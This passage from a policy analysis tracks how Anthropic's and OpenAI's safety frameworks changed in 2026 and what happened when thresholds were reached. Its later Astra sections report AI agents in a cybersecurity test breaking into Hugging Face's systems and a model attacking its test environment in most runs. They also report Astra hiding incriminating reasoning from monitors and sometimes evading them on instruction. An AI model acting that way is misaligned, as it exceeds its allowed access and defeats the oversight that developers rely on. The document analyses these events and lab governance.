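Version 3.0 loosens the policy substantially. Karnofsky called the move away from implied promises to pause "the biggest change". Anthropic made the change openly. It explained in the policy's introduction that the old version had committed it to acceptable risk levels regardless of what others did, and that the new one does not. Karnofsky and Kaplan both defended the decision in public.

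Anthropic's changelog entry for its most important policy revision to date is two sentences long. It calls the new version a comprehensive rewrite and links to the announcement for a summary. The announcement refers to "more realistic unilateral commitments" and never uses the word "pause".

The announcement also leaves out several removals. The new policy drops the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher and the written safety case that went with it. It also no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons, a change that Williams and Freund noticed and for which they found no explanation in the policy. These changes quietly loosened the policy, and without a redline they were easy to miss among so much new text.

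### What counts as doubling the rate of progress

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. It twice changed the research-automation threshold, which determines when a model counts as "highly capable". Most of Appendix A and the requirement for outside review depend on that classification.

In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers asked whether this meant doubling the speed at which AI improves or merely making researchers twice as productive. Anthropic chose the speed of improvement, measured across AI capabilities as a whole, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on April 2.

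Anthropic illustrated the difference with a hypothetical normal year in which developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". Two such years would multiply to an 81-fold scaleup (9 × 9), so doubling the rate of progress means reaching 81-fold in one year, not 18-fold.

Making researchers twice as productive would fall well short of that. Even if it doubled the rate of progress in algorithms, algorithms would become nine times as efficient in a year. With computing power still tripling, the combined gain would be 27-fold. To reach 81-fold with the same growth in computing power, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold in a year, which normally takes three years.

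On this point, Anthropic clarified the threshold without raising it. "Two years of AI progress" most naturally refers to progress in AI, so the new threshold would seem higher only to a reader who had taken the phrase to mean productivity.

Other parts of the same edit did change the threshold. A model now also crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. This second route makes the threshold easier to reach. Anthropic also replaced the fixed 2018–2024 baseline with the rate of progress it would expect without significant help from AI, which nobody can observe, and it now requires a plausible link between the faster progress and automation. On its website, Anthropic said that neither of the version's two main updates significantly changed the policy's substance. In the policy's changelog, it admitted that the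 edit to the threshold involved "some substantive changes".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective July 8, raised the threshold. Progress must now be twice as fast as the expected rate without AI and also twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress that Anthropic saw before AI contributed much. Suppose progress had once run at ninefold a year and would have slowed to threefold without AI, but AI tools kept it at ninefold. That is twice the expected rate, since it fits two years of threefold progress in one (3 × 3 = 9), so it could have met the test in version 3.1. It fails the new test, which requires 81-fold progress in a year (9 × 9).

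Anthropic disclosed this change and explained that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace isn't, even if AI is doing much of the work. That reasoning is reasonable, although a company whose research would stall without its own models has arguably automated a good deal of it. The changelog omits a smaller change in wording. In version 3.1 it was enough that the trend "could lead" to even greater acceleration, but in version 3.4 this has to seem likely.

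The timing is again awkward, because Anthropic's August Risk Report assessed its models as of July 15, a week after the company raised the threshold. Mowshowitz found the new wording acceptable but harder to parse, and argued in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that companies should need much stronger reasons to change a rule "in response to a pending event". He wanted companies to honor a threshold even when crossing it seems harmless, but now expects them to rewrite it.

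### Biological weapons, the trust and the smaller edits

Version 3.3, of May 26, changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Previously, a model crossed it by significantly helping a team to make weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. The damage now need only be comparable to that of COVID-19, which makes the threshold stricter on the company. But the model must now be able to replace a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred people, so that a well-funded team could design and deploy the weapon without recruiting one.

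Each version of the threshold covers models that the other misses. A model that replaces the specialist in making a weapon as deadly as COVID-19 crosses the new threshold but not the old one. A model that greatly speeds up a team that already has its specialist, and is working on something far worse, could cross only the old one. Mowshowitz thought it reasonable to focus mainly on the shortage of experts but worried about ignoring other routes. In its changelog, Anthropic described the purpose of the revision as "to better track the threat model of concern", which leaves out that the threshold became looser in one respect and stricter in another, although the company also published a redline.

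Version 3.2, dated April 29, only tightened the policy. Anthropic now needs the Long-Term Benefit Trust's approval when choosing outside reviewers, where before it only had to consult the trust. The trust can also demand an outside review of any Risk Report, even when the policy doesn't require one. According to Mowshowitz, the trust had not used this power for the August report, and he thought it should next time.

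Two other edits in version 3.1 loosened requirements, and Anthropic didn't clearly disclose either. In version 3.0, the company promised that "separate internal reviewers" would comment on each Risk Report. Version 3.1 still includes a promise of internal feedback but no longer requires separate reviewers, and in the changelog Anthropic disclosed only that it had revised how it uses the feedback. Anthropic also narrowed the rule on unreleased models. A Risk Report previously had to cover any unreleased model that posed significantly more risk than the company's public models. Now it has to cover an unreleased model only if that model poses significantly more risk than those in an earlier Risk Report, some of which may also be unreleased. This change appears in the redline but not in the changelog.

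In version 3.4, which appears to be the latest, Anthropic also stopped promising to show unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. At least 200 employees must see the unredacted version, and the rest get a lightly redacted copy. Anthropic said that as the company grew, some information had become too sensitive to share so widely. The change weakens a check on secrecy, because Anthropic had been counting on its staff to object if the public version hid too much. In return, it must now disclose every redaction in the public version.

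## Outside checks and the first thresholds reached, 2026

When OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025, no regulator could have penalized it for leaving a change out of the changelog. California and the European Union now have rules on how developers revise their frameworks, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported crossing a threshold that had looked distant when they wrote it, so outsiders could then compare the revised policies with what the companies did.

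### What the law requires when a framework changes

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, sets the 30-day deadline for publishing and justifying a material change, and also requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act will also require large developers to publish their frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

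Developers that sign the European Union's Code of Practice agree to assess their frameworks every year and keep a changelog. Signing is voluntary but helps a company show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the act.

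OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out a procedure for meeting these duties. The company's lawyers oversee updates, and material ones go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary. OpenAI must then publish the changes and its reasons in a changelog within 30 days. In the beta version of the Preparedness Framework, it had promised to give its reasons only inside the company.

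The deadline runs from the date of the update, so a change can be a month old before the public hears of it. OpenAI also decides which changes are material, and it might not have counted dropping the tests of fine-tuned models, a change Steven Adler noticed in 2025.

A more basic problem is that these duties may not cover the policies critics care about. OpenAI designates the Frontier Governance Framework, not the Preparedness Framework, as its framework under both sets of rules. Anthropic likewise keeps a compliance document separate from its RSP. When OpenAI (2026) announced the Frontier Governance Framework in May, it called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and said that it includes practices beyond what the law requires. OpenAI could arguably loosen one of those extra practices without having to explain the change to a regulator.

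For cyberattacks, the top tier in the Frontier Governance Framework has almost the same definition as the Critical level in the Preparedness Framework. But the compliance document leaves out the Preparedness Framework's rule about halting development at that level. Its nearest equivalent is a line that OpenAI may approve a model for "continued development" if the remaining risk is acceptable.

A regulator could reply that a document's contents matter more than its label. OpenAI describes a framework under California's law as its protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which also fairly describes the Preparedness Framework. The compliance document cites an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of who approves releases. This argument appears to be untested.

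The law has broadened what OpenAI covers, though. The company dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, but "harmful manipulation" is one of the four risks in the compliance document. OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory and has set no tiers for it. The document also covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, starting at a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

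### The Summer 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a broader outside check, though it has no legal force. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, so the grades could reflect Anthropic's version 3.0 but not the July change to its research-automation threshold.

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Some had made their pledges depend on what competitors did. According to the reviewers, this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

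The finding fits Anthropic best, since it openly gave up a general commitment to pause. It is less clear for the others:

- OpenAI added a competitor clause in Version 2 but kept the rule about halting development at Critical. It weakened its pledge without voiding it.
- Google DeepMind had less to give up, because its first framework already gave it an alternative to pausing. In its 2025 revision it added that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.
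- Meta is on the reviewers' list, but their main recommendations to the company do not mention pauses. They urge only Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse their retreat.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, went further and said that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". As written, OpenAI's policy doesn't allow that, because it still requires adequate safeguards for a High-capability model. Russell has a better case against Anthropic, which doesn't promise to delay if it is in a close race with a careless competitor.

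Anthropic still received the highest grade for its safety framework, a B-. Its overall grade was C+, the same as the previous winter, before it dropped the pause commitment. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C. Reviewers could weight the indicators as they chose, and they credited Anthropic for transparency and for the detail in its framework. A company can therefore loosen an important promise and keep its grade if it documents its practices well.

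The panel was not neutral about AI risk. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risks, and that Russell and several other reviewers share its concerns. The institute also keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the most worried reviewers pulled the averages down. This is a reason for caution about the grades, but it matters less for the finding on pause pledges, which anyone can check against the policies.

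Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta answered the institute's survey, but Axios reported only one company's response to the index, from Mistral, which ranked last. Mistral argued that the index penalizes developers who release their models' weights and leave customers to add their own safety controls.

By the time of the index, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute noted that each wanted a pause only if companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together under terms that outsiders could verify.

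### Astra and the rule about halting

Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical in any category. The rating came after an accident in which AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved in the accident, but OpenAI's responses to the accident and the rating overlapped.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI had concluded about Astra | What it did |
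|---|---|---|
| August 7 | It "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability | Paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
| August 18 | The same | Reported a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| August 28 | The same | Restarted the large run |
| September 1 | Astra is Critical | Judged the safeguards sufficient for release |
| September 3 | The same | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

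Version 2 required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls for that level. OpenAI never fully halted work on Astra. It said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing only the activities that did not meet its new controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the plan as the slowdown the framework required, although the framework required a halt.

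Whether OpenAI broke its rule depends on when the rule began to apply. If a model counts as Critical only once the company has decided that it is, the rule applied from September 1, when the new safeguards were already in place. If a model counts as Critical whenever the company cannot rule that out, OpenAI should have stopped all development on August 7 unless it had already specified suitable safeguards. The stricter reading has some support in the Frontier Governance Framework, where OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had.

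Even on the stricter reading, the halt might have been short. Version 2 asks OpenAI to specify safeguards, and the company had already listed stricter controls in its August 7 announcement. By August 18 it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Many Astra workloads were still on hold because they did not yet meet those requirements. OpenAI arguably kept to the purpose of the rule by letting work resume only where the new protections were ready, although a reader who took "halt" literally would have expected more.

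In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI applied Version 2's definition of Critical and reported strong evidence that Astra met it, rather than moving the threshold to avoid that rating. Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that could run commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI had some room to argue for a lower rating, because Irregular, a security firm that also tested Astra, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

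The decision to release Astra is harder to judge. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, as Version 2 requires. In tests that tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. In another test, based on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol attempted an attack in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

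OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that Astra was better than Sol at keeping incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read. When testers told Astra to evade those monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. People could reasonably disagree about whether such safeguards are sufficient, and Version 2 lets OpenAI decide.

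### A rewrite without a text

OpenAI announced on August 18 that it would change the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment, partly because the Hugging Face incident had exposed a gap. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

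OpenAI's new practices are stricter than its old ones. It now monitors all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

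OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". On November 18 it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, another account of its safeguards. It does not appear to have published a new Preparedness Framework by early December, so nobody can yet say whether the rewrite is stricter than Version 2.

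Until it does, many of the new rules exist mainly in blog posts. If OpenAI has described a practice only in a post, it can drop the practice without amending its policy or adding to a changelog. OpenAI will also have to decide whether the new text keeps the rule about halting at Critical. If it removes the rule, it will have done so soon after first having to apply it.

It is also disputed whether OpenAI still has the team that would carry out the framework. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies this and says the team remains.

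OpenAI has since held back a model without citing a capability threshold. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported on September 28 that the company was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior. OpenAI probably lost something by delaying, which is evidence that its internal standards constrain it somewhat. But outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short, or whether OpenAI will apply the same standard next time.

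### Anthropic crosses its research-automation threshold

Anthropic disclosed on November 10, in its share-offering filing, that it had met its research-automation threshold. It based this determination on models it expected to have, which is the cautious way to apply a threshold because the rules take effect before the dangerous model exists.

In its November review, METR derived an acceleration factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's unredacted August Risk Report, so the company may already have been close to the threshold of 2. In Anthropic's illustration, a factor of 2 would produce an 81-fold gain in a year, and a factor of 1.97 would produce a 76-fold gain. Nobody can estimate how fast research would have gone without AI precisely enough to tell the two apart.

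Even a slight acceleration after the report's mid-July cutoff would have put the company above 2 by November. The figure was so close to the threshold that a small change in wording, such as the one Anthropic had made that month, could have decided whether the company had crossed it.

Crossing the threshold changed fairly little about what Anthropic had to do. Once the company has a "highly capable" model, the rule on outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports takes effect, and its two conditional promises to delay become relevant. The policy no longer requires the stronger security that version 2.1 required at a similar threshold.

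A share-offering filing is an unusual place to announce that a company has reached a safety threshold. One advantage over a voluntary policy is that investors can sue over misleading statements in the filing.

Anthropic paused releases on November 30, nine months after giving up its general commitment to pause. The decision counts against the fear that a company would never pause once it was no longer required to. It also gives some support to Holden Karnofsky's view that people shouldn't judge Anthropic's intentions by how tightly its policy binds it.

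But a company that stops voluntarily can resume whenever it chooses. Under the old policy, outsiders could have asked whether the ASL-4 safeguards were ready and objected if Anthropic resumed without them. The current policy gives them no comparable test unless one of its two conditions for delay applies, and Anthropic decides whether one does.
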